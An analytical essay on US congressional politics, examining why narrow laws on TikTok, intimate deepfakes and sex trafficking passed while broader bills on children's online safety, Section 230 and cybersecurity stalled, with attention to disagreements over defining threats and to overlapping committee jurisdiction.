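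The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before its deadline of 19 January 2025, and TikTok then went offline in the United States for about half a day. When Trump took office on 20 January, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the order several times. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump's orders therefore kept the app running for a year without authorisation from Congress.

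In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. It kept 19.9 percent, just under the Act's 20 percent limit. The Act also forbids the seller and the new owner to cooperate on the algorithm that recommends videos, yet the venture was to license ByteDance's algorithm. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, had warned about such a licence when the plan emerged in September 2025. The President decides whether a sale satisfies the Act, and Trump had already approved the plan.

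### Intimate deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio, usually made with AI. In 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an app to turn ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old classmate, into deepfake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them taken down. In June 2024 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can penalise those that do not.

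The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 without a recorded vote. Leaders then added it to a year-end spending bill, but that package collapsed for unrelated reasons and the original bill lapsed. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, the House followed by 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Civil liberties groups objected that the removal rule had few safeguards against false requests, but almost no member of Congress voted against the bill for that reason.

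The DEFIANCE Act, a companion measure that would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them, has moved more slowly. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but it had advanced no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### The Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 to 2024

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research showing that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led five subcommittee hearings and introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022 (Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*, 2026). The bill would have required platforms to put minors on the strongest privacy settings by default, give parents more control and submit to independent audits. It would also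 have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to young users.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by 28 to 0 in July 2022, but negotiators left it out of that December's spending law. The committee approved a new version in 2023. Some LGBTQ groups feared that state attorneys general would use the bill's duty of care against websites that help gay and transgender teenagers. In February 2024 the sponsors gave the FTC alone the power to enforce that duty, and several of those groups dropped their opposition.

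On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3, combined with a bill to strengthen children's privacy law. Wyden, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah voted against it. The full Senate had not voted on KOSA before.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version that September, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in December that lawmakers had to be sure the duty of care did not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. KOSA expired when that Congress ended. In May 2024, Congress did enact a smaller child-safety law, the REPORT Act, which requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and grooming to a national clearinghouse.

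### The two versions of 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 and gathered about 75 co-sponsors. House Republicans rewrote the bill at least three times in two years, removing the duty of care to win over Republican members and to protect the law against legal challenges (Washington Times, 2026).

On 3 March 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, introduced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, which included the House's KOSA and 11 other measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) records that the Speaker referred the bill to both Energy and Commerce and Judiciary. Energy and Commerce approved it two days later along party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Democrats objected that it would displace too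 many state laws without a strong enough federal standard to replace them.

Guthrie needed Democratic votes to use suspension of the rules, and in June he made a deal with Pallone, by then the committee's senior Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported the agreement on 22 June. It turned the federal ceiling into a floor, added privacy protections for children and created a registry of data brokers. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The negotiators removed a provision that would have let platforms consider technical feasibility in their policies on harm. They also extended the bill's controls, which had covered design features that result in compulsive use, to features that encourage it.

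The full bill would block private messaging for children under 13 and disappearing messages for teenagers under 17, and it would require pornography websites to check users' ages (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It would also require AI chatbots to disclose to minors that they are not human and to give them a suicide hotline number (Voteview, 2026, *119th Congress > House > Vote 588*).

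The House passed the bill on 29 June by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the 256 it needed. It was considered under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority and prevented members from offering an amendment to restore the duty of care. The margin was much thinner than the Senate's 91 to 3 two years before. Some Democrats backed the bill as the best available from a Republican House. Ted Lieu of California told Politico that it was a good first step, but "not how I would write the bill" (*Kids safety package wins House approval*, reprinted by his office). But of Connecticut's five House members, all Democrats, only Jim Himes voted yes, CT Mirror (2026) reported.

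By then the two chambers had settled one old dispute by agreeing that states could pass stricter laws. They had also come closer on another, over what a platform must know about a user's age before the rules apply. House members had long wanted "actual knowledge", which allowed a company to rely on whatever age a child typed in. The KIDS Act's version of KOSA also covers a company that "should have known" the user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to read this as covering anything a reasonably diligent company would have found out (*The House Passes the KIDS Act*, 2026). Two other parts of the bill use a test that is harder to meet, under which a company must have deliberately avoided finding out.

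The remaining difference between the bills was the duty of care. The House bill would require platforms to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on certain harms. The Senate bill would require reasonable care in designing the product, and it covered a longer list of harms. Suppose a drug dealer finds teenage customers through an app's friend suggestions. The House bill would require the company to have and enforce a reasonable policy against drug sales. Under the Senate bill, the company would also have to show that it had taken reasonable care in designing the suggestion feature.

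Supporters of the Senate bill did not think the House version was a useful start. Cantwell said it would help companies get out of lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The bill's text gives some reason to doubt this, since it expressly preserves the state product liability and tort law that people use to sue over harmful products, according to the Congressional Research Service. The more realistic worry may be that a company might still tell a jury it had met the federal standard. On the other side, John Perrino of the Internet Society told The Record that the trouble with a duty of care is who decides what is reasonable, since that can change with each administration. Blumenthal answered that KOSA regulates design and would not allow officials to sue over speech.

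Blackburn was meanwhile trying to pass KOSA another way, in a package with limits on state AI laws, which the White House wanted. She and Cruz discussed the package with Trump on 20 July, but he did not endorse it, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) had reported in June that White House staff disagreed about how many state AI laws a deal should override.

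The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, and CT Mirror reported that nobody dissented. The committee also approved two bills on children's use of AI chatbots and one on AI toys. A bill to make pornography websites check ages won a 15 to 13 party-line vote, but the committee must vote again because too few senators attended in person. The House had already passed a similar age-check rule in the KIDS Act.

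Blackburn told the committee that the Senate would not accept the House version, which she called "toothless". Thune, now the Senate majority leader, would decide KOSA's next step. The Record quoted Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, who thought a voice vote in the full Senate unlikely and doubted that Thune would spend time on cloture. Cloture can take more than a week if opponents use all the time the rules allow, even for a bill that won 91 votes in 2024. Congress was in session for only a few weeks between August and the November elections and also had to fund the government.

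Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on the competing bills as of 9 October. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise after the elections. That would give negotiators one more provision to agree on before both bills lapse on 3 January 2027.

### What the enacted laws have in common

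| Law | Who must act | What they must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex trafficking law, 2018 | Website operators | Not promote prostitution or knowingly assist sex trafficking | When the operator has the intent or knowledge |
| TikTok law, 2024 | ByteDance, app stores and hosting companies | Sell the app, or stop carrying it | After a fixed date, while ByteDance keeps control |
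| Take It Down Act, 2025 | People who post images, and platforms | Not publish the images; remove them within 48 hours | When someone posts, or when a victim asks |

All three laws target a particular act or company, and the conduct they forbid is unusual. Most platforms do not take part in child trafficking, answer to a hostile government or want to host fake nude images of schoolgirls. None of the laws limits what data an ordinary company may collect, how it ranks posts or how it treats smaller competitors, and none prevents states from passing stricter laws. The smaller measures that Congress attached to other bills, on government phones, merger fees and foreign data sales, are similarly specific.

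The three enacted laws won more than two-thirds of the vote in every recorded vote on final passage, but so did KOSA in the Senate in 2024. They differ from KOSA more clearly in speed. Congress enacted the TikTok law seven weeks after Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced it, and the other two within about a year of their introduction. KOSA has been before Congress since February 2022.

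## The view that lawmakers never agreed on the threat

The sex trafficking, TikTok and deepfake laws each forbid a particular act, so a member could vote for one without deciding what social media does to people in general. Sponsors of broader bills have had to decide that, and on one view their bills fail because members who sounded equally worried turn out to be worried about different things once a text is drafted.

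Alarm is enough to put a subject on the agenda. After a large data breach, a senator can demand action on cyberattacks without saying whether the problem is foreign spies, careless companies or ordinary thieves. Colleagues with any of those worries can join in, and they can all hold hearings and give speeches without having to choose which problem they mean.

A statute has to define the threat, because somebody will have to judge whether a given company broke the law. If members would define the threat differently, each draft loses the support of some who shared the alarm.

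Suppose 90 of the 100 senators are alarmed about online harm but divide evenly into three camps, each with its own account of the problem. A bill written for one camp starts with 30 votes and needs 60 for cloture. If the first camp cannot accept the clause that would win over a second, the bill still has only 30 votes, even though 90 senators are alarmed.

Disagreement stops a bill only if the members who lose the argument over its wording would rather have no law than the law on offer. If they would accept a version they like less, whichever version reaches the floor will pass. In 2012 Patrick Leahy was willing to do that, but Ron Wyden was not. So for each subject, it matters why the losing members preferred no law.

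### Opposite complaints about Section 230

Senators raised both complaints about Section 230, that platforms leave up too much and that they take down too much, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing with the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter on 28 October 2020. Two weeks earlier, Twitter had blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son. Ted Cruz asked Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who had elected him to decide what the press could report. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the witnesses that the problem was the dangerous posts they left up.

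In 2020 both main candidates for President wanted to repeal Section 230. Biden complained that Facebook was spreading claims it knew to be false. Trump accused the platforms of silencing conservatives, and in December he vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left Section 230 in place, but Congress overrode the veto.

This agreement meant little because each side proposed bills that would have pushed platforms towards the conduct the other side was complaining about. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed that the largest platforms should lose their immunity unless they could prove to the FTC that they moderated posts without political bias. In 2021 Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed removing immunity from platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency. Under Klobuchar's bill, a platform that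 kept recommending a 2021 post claiming that a Covid vaccine makes women infertile would have risked lawsuits over it. Under Hawley's, a platform that buried such posts would have risked its immunity for everything else it carried, if the posts came mostly from one party's supporters.

Repeal of Section 230 is the one change that both camps have asked for in the same words. In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone proposed letting the law expire at the end of 2025, to force the platforms to negotiate a replacement. But repeal without a replacement would leave the courts to work out the new rules, and two cases from before 1996 reached opposite results. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for libels in a newsletter it carried without reading. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for its users' posts, because it screened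 them. If those rules returned, a company might stop moderating, or it might delete anything that could bring a lawsuit. The first result would dismay Markey and the second would dismay Cruz, and neither could be sure which one repeal would produce.

A single bill could serve both camps to some extent. In 2020 Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Thune proposed making platforms publish their moderation rules, answer users' complaints and remove posts that a court had found illegal. Their bill offered something both to people whose posts had been removed and to people whom posts had defamed, and it took no position on whether platforms remove too much. Neither chamber has voted on it. One reason may be that most of the posts people argue about are lawful, so the bill did not address the main complaints.

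Even if Congress agreed, the lawfulness of those posts would also be an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that a platform may be engaging in protected expression when it decides what to display. Courts might therefore strike down a law that ordered platforms to be neutral or to delete lawful falsehoods.

House negotiators avoided the subject of Section 230 in 2026. A clause in the KIDS Act (Congressional Record, 2026) provides that nothing in the act may "expand, limit the scope of, or alter the meaning of" Section 230.

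### Two lists of harms to children

On children's safety, the two sides differ over which harms a platform must answer for, but they do not want opposite things. The table compares the two lists. The Senate wording comes from the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as Marsha Blackburn introduced it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the version the Commerce Committee approved in August 2026 keeps all three entries that the House bill lacks.

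| Subject | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, addiction, suicide | "Eating disorders, substance use disorders, and suicidal behaviors" | Not listed |
| Depression and anxiety | "Depressive disorders and anxiety disorders", if "clinically diagnosable" and related to compulsive use | Not listed |
| Compulsive use | "Patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage" | Not listed as a harm |
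| Violence and harassment | "Physical violence or online harassment activity" serious enough to affect a major life activity | "Threats of physical violence" serious enough to affect a major life activity |
| Sexual abuse | "Sexual exploitation and abuse of minors" | "Sexual exploitation and abuse" |
| Drugs and similar products | "Distribution, sale, or use" of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol | The same |
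| Money | "Financial harms caused by unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | "Any financial harm caused by deceptive practices" |

The smaller differences matter too. If classmates mock a girl online every day but never threaten her, the Senate list can cover it as harassment and the House list cannot. The House wording on violence also became narrower over time: a December draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) listed threats of violence without any test of how serious they were. The House entry on money leaves out the word "unfair". In 2014 the FTC made Apple refund parents whose children had run up charges inside games without their consent, and the agency treated the practice as unfair. (The House bill deals with that problem elsewhere, by letting parents restrict purchases.)

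Most entries that appear on both lists are already crimes or fraud. The three that appear only on the Senate's list are illnesses and habits, which lawful posts can contribute to. That makes them hard to add to the other list or drop from the Senate's.

If House leaders added them, they would lose people who worry about speech. Zach Lilly of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the House bill was a real effort to improve on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime", but he still objected to any law that treats legal speech as inherently harmful. Speaker Mike Johnson had voiced a similar fear about the duty of care in 2024. The legal risk is real, because courts apply their strictest test to rules that restrict speech based on its content, and a duty to prevent eating disorders could lead a platform to hide lawful posts about food and weight. The Senate's drafters tried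 to limit this risk. Their bill would not require platforms to stop minors from searching for anything, and officials could not enforce it based on a user's viewpoint.

Leaving out the three entries loses people who came to the subject because of them. The Instagram research that prompted the Senate's 2021 hearings was about how teenage girls felt about their bodies. Richard Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the House passed it, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Issue One, a political reform group that had worked for KOSA since its inception, also turned against the House text. Its *Vote No on the KIDS Act* calls the text "a gutted version" and objects that the KOSA provisions no longer cover video games, messaging apps or streaming services. Issue One feared that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children,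 could argue that the bill did not apply to it, but Pallone, on the House floor, named Roblox as an example of what the bill covered.

A 14-year-old might watch one video about dieting, and the app might then play her harsher and harsher ones until she stops eating. Under the Senate bill, the company would have had to take reasonable care in designing its autoplay and recommendations if a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and agreed that those features contributed to it. The House bill would require no policy on eating disorders, and a separate clause rules out any duty of care. But if the company knew or should have known her age, the House bill would require it to let her turn off personalised recommendations and to start her on the most protective setting it offered.

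That overlap and the House debate both weaken the claim that the two chambers see different threats. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who wrote the House's KOSA, told members that it focused on documented risks, including eating disorders and self-harm, but neither is on the bill's list. Brett Guthrie paid tribute to two mothers in the gallery, Deb Schmill and Maurine Molak. Schmill's daughter Becca died in 2020 after taking drugs containing fentanyl that she bought through social media, and the House list covers drug sales. Molak's son David killed himself in 2016 after months of online bullying, which the House list covers only when the bullying includes serious threats of violence.

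Nobody in that debate denied that these things were harms, but members disagreed over whether a company should be liable for them. Because a threat definition includes who must act, this still counts as a failure to agree on the threat. But a standard that loose makes the explanation impossible to disprove, since any two members who split over a regulatory bill disagree about who must do what. A stricter test is whether one side denies that the other side's harm is a harm. The dispute over Section 230 meets this test, because what Cruz called censorship was close to what Markey was asking for, but the disputes over the children's bills mostly do not.

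The House has not always resisted the duty of care, either. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024), a committee draft of KOSA from that September, still had a section with that title.

In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) argued that without the duty of care the House bill would only preserve the status quo. If they are right, senators who prefer no law to the House's lose nothing by waiting. Pallone's answer was that the House had left the duty of care to the states. He told members that the clause on state law was meant to let states impose a duty of care themselves and to let lawsuits already based on one continue. On his reading, the House bill is better than nothing, even for someone who wants the Senate's list.

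### What cybersecurity protects

In 2012, the year the Senate twice blocked the Cybersecurity Act, the law professor Derek Bambauer wrote that "no one can agree precisely what cybersecurity means, or requires". Stevens (2018) quotes the line in *Global Cybersecurity* and explains that, after governments began using the term in the 2000s, it spread faster than people could settle its meaning. The word was in use by the late 1980s, but even the technicians who did the work did not call themselves cybersecurity professionals until the 2000s.

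In "Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" (2009), Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum explained what the competing meanings are about. The Copenhagen School is a group of security scholars who study how speakers turn a subject into a security issue by persuading an audience that something it values, called the referent object, is in mortal danger. In an invasion, the referent object is plainly the state. In talk about cybersecurity, Hansen and Nissenbaum found several: the network and the individual user, and, tied to these, the state, society, the nation and the economy. A speaker can shift from one to another without noticing. When criminals lock a hospital's computers, the thing in danger may be the patients, the hospital's finances, the medical records or the country's ability to withstand an attack, and each suggests a different law.

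Myriam Dunn Cavelty, who studies cybersecurity politics at ETH Zurich, found a similar split among researchers in her 2018 analysis of publications, which Stevens summarises. It identified two main clusters. Technical researchers treat cybersecurity as repairing faulty machines, which leads naturally to standards for whoever makes or runs them. Social scientists are more concerned with people who misuse machines, which leads to relying on police, soldiers and diplomats. In 2012 Joseph Lieberman's bill leaned towards the technical approach and John McCain's towards the social scientists' approach.

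Dunn Cavelty and Wenger, in *Cyber Security Politics*, call cybersecurity a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem that resists any clear definition or final solution. The people involved have different values and goals, so few solutions satisfy enough of them. They also describe cybersecurity as rising on the political agenda while spreading into more areas of policy. That fits the argument, because the subject causes more alarm as it rises and takes on new definitions of harm as it spreads. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, for example, some people counted propaganda as a cyber threat too. The political scientist Jonathan Lewallen has connected this uncertainty about definition to the number of committees that take up the subject.

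The 2012 Senate debate fits Hansen and Nissenbaum's account. All four senators talked about cybersecurity, but McCain mainly wanted to protect the state, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe wanted to protect the people who depend on electricity and water, and Wyden wanted to protect the individual.

However, this scholarship only partly explains the votes. It is about governments, experts and academic journals more than about members of Congress, so it shows that the word was confusing but not that the confusion lost the bill any votes. Privacy concerns lost it few, and winning back every Democrat who voted no would not have been enough. Most of the missing votes belonged to Republicans who objected to security standards or to how Harry Reid was running the debate. Some of those Republicans would probably have fought federal standards for any industry, whatever they thought cybersecurity meant.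 But a general dislike of regulation cannot fully explain their opposition, because the House Republican task force had accepted limited rules for power and water plants only a year before.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on a law without agreeing on why they want it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article of that name. One person wants to protect endangered species because humans owe it to nature, another because ecosystems may collapse without them, and a third because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. All three can support the same protection. If they had to agree on a reason first, they might end up with no protection. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, but the point applies at least as well to legislators, who do not have to give reasons for their votes.

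If he is right, the lack of a shared threat definition may help a bill. The TikTok law is an example. Chinese data collection and Chinese influence are different harms with different victims, but making ByteDance sell the app addressed both, so lawmakers did not have to choose between them.

Defenders of the definitional view can reply that this works for a vote on a rule but fails when the text has to list harms or assign liability. Sunstein's article partly supports them by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. In one, people accept a particular result but differ over the theory behind it. In the other, they accept a general principle but differ over what it requires, as when people who all favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. "Children should be safe online" is a principle of the second kind. Everyone accepts it, but it doesn't settle whether a bill should list anxiety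 as a harm.

The children's safety bills allow a rough test of this reply, because each contains both sorts of provision. The provisions that prescribe an act are much alike. Both bills would require platforms to let minors limit who can contact them, restrict the sharing of their location and opt out of personalised recommendations, with the most protective setting as the default. Both would also give parents a way to see and cap the time their children spend, and forbid advertising drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling to users the platform knows are minors. Members who worry about predators and members who worry about lost sleep can vote for all of this without discussing their reasons. The chambers disagree over the section that lists harms and makes companies answer for them, as we would expect if the reply is right.

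The Senate's 2024 vote is harder to explain, because KOSA contained a list of harms and a duty of care and still passed by 91 to 3. A list seems able to hold a coalition together too, because each group finds its own concern there and need not care much about the rest. Trouble starts only when an entry looks dangerous to another group, as the entry on eating disorders did to people worried about censorship. Few senators had such worries, or few thought them worth a no vote. The House never voted on a text with the duty of care, so nobody knows how many members would have opposed it. The disagreement may have been confined to a fairly small number of Republicans whose support their leaders did not want to lose.

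Congress can also assign liability without listing the prohibited conduct. In 1914 it banned "unfair methods of competition" and left the FTC to work out which methods those were, because legislators expected businesses to invent new tricks faster than any statute could name them. In 1938 it added a similarly open ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the KIDS Act would rely on that ban for its enforcement.

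The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) also began with a vague definition of harm. The 2022 version would have required platforms to act in a minor's "best interests" and prevent "physical, emotional, developmental, or material harms". It named specific harms only as examples. A Senate committee struck that wording, and by 2025 the bill counted depression only if a doctor could diagnose it. Vagueness is a particular weakness in a law that affects speech, because courts expect people to be able to tell in advance what it restricts. It also lets whoever enforces the law decide what counts as harm, which worried the LGBTQ groups that opposed KOSA in 2023.

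So a narrower version of the reply holds. A bill that leaves its wording open can pass Congress if enough members trust the official who will settle the details, or are willing to argue about them later. Congress left CISA to settle the scope of the 2022 incident-reporting law, and companies have been disputing it with the agency ever since.

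## The view that divided committees are to blame

Even when lawmakers agree on what a threat is and what companies should do about it, their bill has to get through the committees that share jurisdiction over the subject. On this view, that alone can stop a broad bill.

Suppose a member of the House writes a bill to protect hospitals from ransomware. It sets security standards for hospitals, cuts Medicare payments to those that ignore them, puts the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of inspections, and lengthens prison sentences for attackers. The Speaker would probably send it to four committees: Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, Homeland Security, and Judiciary. Any of the four chairs could then block it. If each chair is 80 percent likely to let the bill through, and they decide independently, it gets past all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with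 80 percent for a bill that needed only one of them.

That sum exaggerates the problem. The four chairs belong to the same party and answer to the same leaders, so they tend to support or oppose a bill together. The Speaker can also give a committee a deadline, after which the bill moves on without it. Still, every extra committee adds delay and one more person to persuade.

A chair may also object for reasons that have nothing to do with hospitals. A committee that controls a subject gets hearings, press coverage and the attention of the industries it oversees, and a chair who lets another committee take one bill may lose the next one too. When a House chair agrees to let a bill go ahead without a markup, the chair writes a letter saying that the committee is not giving up its claim to the subject, and the lead committee prints the letter in its report. So chairs do guard their territory,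 but when they don't mind the bill itself, they can do so with a letter instead of holding it up.

Each committee may write only the parts of a bill within its jurisdiction, so members who want to get something passed write bills that fall under a single committee. The five cybersecurity laws of December 2014 fit this pattern, and no committee was responsible for identifying what they left out. Four came from the homeland security committees, and the fifth, on the standards agency, came from the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees that agency.

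### How many committees have a claim

The number of committees involved in cybersecurity depends on what one counts. The Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that nearly every committee had received a cybersecurity bill. This is the broadest measure and probably the least informative, since one clause in a long bill can be enough to send it to a committee.

Hearings are a better sign of which committees take an interest. *Rebooting Congressional Cybersecurity Oversight*, published in January 2020 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists at least 56 hearings involving cybersecurity in 2017 and 2018, held by 17 committees, although its separate figures for the House and Senate add up to only 15. From January 2019 until the paper appeared, CNAS counted at least 13 hearings by seven committees. Congress has about 40 committees, so fewer than half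 held a hearing on the subject even in the busier period.

Members who wanted reform cited a larger number. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who worked on cybersecurity for most of his time in the House, used to say that about 80 committees and subcommittees had some claim to the issue. Subcommittees account for much of that total, since the two Armed Services committees alone have more than a dozen. Langevin's figure resembles one from the 9/11 Commission, which complained in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Congress responded by giving each chamber a homeland security committee, but the Senate left the Coast Guard and airport security with the Commerce Committee, which did not want to give them up.

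Most of the work falls to a few committees in each chamber. According to CNAS, the Judiciary committees approach cybersecurity through surveillance, computer crime and privacy, the Armed Services committees through military operations, the Intelligence committees through foreign interference in elections, and the Homeland Security committees through federal networks and information sharing. The Judiciary and Armed Services committees fit easily into the criminal, privacy and military framings. CNAS notes that attackers do not care which way they get in, and that nobody coordinates the committees. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, said "Jurisdiction in cyber is a mess" while moderating an episode of HSDF The Podcast.

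### How a committee acquires a new subject

The standard book on how congressional committees claim jurisdiction is David King's *Turf Wars* (1997). Each chamber's written rules list every committee's subjects, but they seldom change, so they give little guidance on a new technology. When a bill on a new subject arrives, the chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on procedure, judges which committee's existing business it most resembles. That decision becomes a precedent for later bills. Members therefore word their bills to resemble their own committee's business, and hold hearings to build up a claim. King argued that the well-known reforms of the written rules mostly confirmed existing precedents.

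If he is right, members have a reason to define a threat so that it falls to their own committee, whatever they believe about it. A bill that treats cyberattacks as a crime goes to Judiciary, and one that treats them as a danger to the power supply has a chance of going to an energy committee. Some of the 2012 debate fits this pattern. John McCain of Armed Services favoured the military, Joseph Lieberman of Homeland Security favoured that department, and Patrick Leahy of Judiciary favoured a new felony. Dianne Feinstein is an exception, because she chaired the Intelligence Committee but backed a civilian exchange for companies' data. Senators also ask for seats on committees that deal with what already worries them, so a match between seat and opinion does not prove that the seat shaped the opinion.

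Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took a more favourable view of overlapping committee jurisdiction in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of insiders can control a subject for years as long as one committee handles it and everyone accepts the insiders' view of it. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. From 1946 it was handled by a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which strongly favoured the industry. Critics worried about safety made no progress there, so they took their case to other committees, the courts and state governments, and Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Writing about biotechnology in "Structure and Opportunity" (2006), Adam Sheingate similarly argued that unclear jurisdiction gives members an opening to draw attention to a new issue.

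Together, these works suggest that a subject shared among many committees will get plenty of hearings and competing bills, but nobody will be well placed to resolve the conflicts between those bills. The Senate's work on cybersecurity before 2012 followed roughly this pattern.

Jonathan Lewallen's *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to cybersecurity. Lewallen starts from the premise that a government has to define a problem, and decide who has authority over it, before it can regulate. New technology disrupts both steps. As cars, hospitals and pipelines went online, more kinds of property became open to attack, and more committees and agencies could claim part of the subject. Lewallen found that Congress, unsure what kind of problem it faced, relied heavily on federal agency officials as witnesses and concentrated on how existing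 regulations could apply. In his account, such scattered authority can lead to piecemeal action within old frameworks, which suits the industries those frameworks already regulate.

Divided committees might suit companies such as pipeline operators. If Congress asks the agency that has overseen pipelines for decades whether its current rules can cover hacking, the agency will probably say they can, with adjustments. Pipeline operators already know those rules and officials, so a new law written by a new committee would be a much bigger risk for them.

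The finding about witnesses is the weakest part of the argument, because agency officials testify a great deal on most subjects. May, Koski and Stramp, in *Issue expertise in policymaking*, studied testimony on critical infrastructure protection, a neighbouring field, and also found that the bureaucracy had an important role. A long list of agency witnesses could therefore reflect confusion about cybersecurity or just the way congressional hearings work. The jurisdictional argument is more convincing because it explains why so many committees could plausibly claim jurisdiction, which the committee counts alone do not.

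### The proposal for a cybersecurity committee

If too many committees are the problem, one remedy is to give the work to a single committee. In July 2011, McCain asked Senate leaders for a temporary select committee (a committee set up for one subject) to write a comprehensive cybersecurity bill. Harry Reid kept to his plan of having the existing chairs combine their work.

The most detailed version of the idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the defence act for 2019. It had members from both chambers as well as outside experts, and its chairmen were Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and Mike Gallagher, who later wrote the TikTok bill. Its *CSC Final Report*, published on 11 March 2020, opens with a short story by Peter Singer and August Cole, set in Washington after a catastrophic cyberattack. The narrator is a congressional aide trying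 to finish a draft bill that the boss has promised to "all the other committees that touch on cybersecurity".

The commission recommended a cybersecurity committee in each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, these would have been modeled on the select committees on intelligence, each with its own expert staff. The Senate and House set up the intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations found that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans and plotted assassinations while several committees shared oversight of them. The Senate still reserved seats on its new committee for members of the four older committees that had a stake in the subject.

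The Cyberspace Solarium Commission recounts that it turned 82 recommendations into 54 legislative proposals and sent them to the appropriate committees of each chamber. The commissioners then had to present the same report several times. Because of the pandemic, they could not testify for more than two months, PubKGroup noted. They appeared before the Senate Homeland Security Committee in May, two House subcommittees over the summer and a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in August. A member opened one of the House hearings by saying that Congress too often saw its duties "through the lens of committee jurisdictions" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020).

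Congress put about two dozen of the commission's other recommendations into the next defence act, including the creation of a National Cyber Director. By 2023 nearly 70 percent of the commission's recommendations, which had grown to 116, were in force or close to it, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that houses the commission's successor project. In FDD's *Assessing America's Cyber Resiliency* (2022), King lists the gains and adds that members of Congress had come to understand much better how urgent the problem was. Congress reorganized parts of the executive branch on the commission's advice, but neither chamber created a cybersecurity committee.

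The plan probably failed because it asked sitting chairs to give up part of their jurisdiction and offered them nothing in return. The House and Senate also set up their committees through their own rules, so supporters could not easily use the common method of adding a measure to the defence bill. Their best opportunity was in January 2021, when the House adopted its rules for the next two years, but those rules did not include the new committee.

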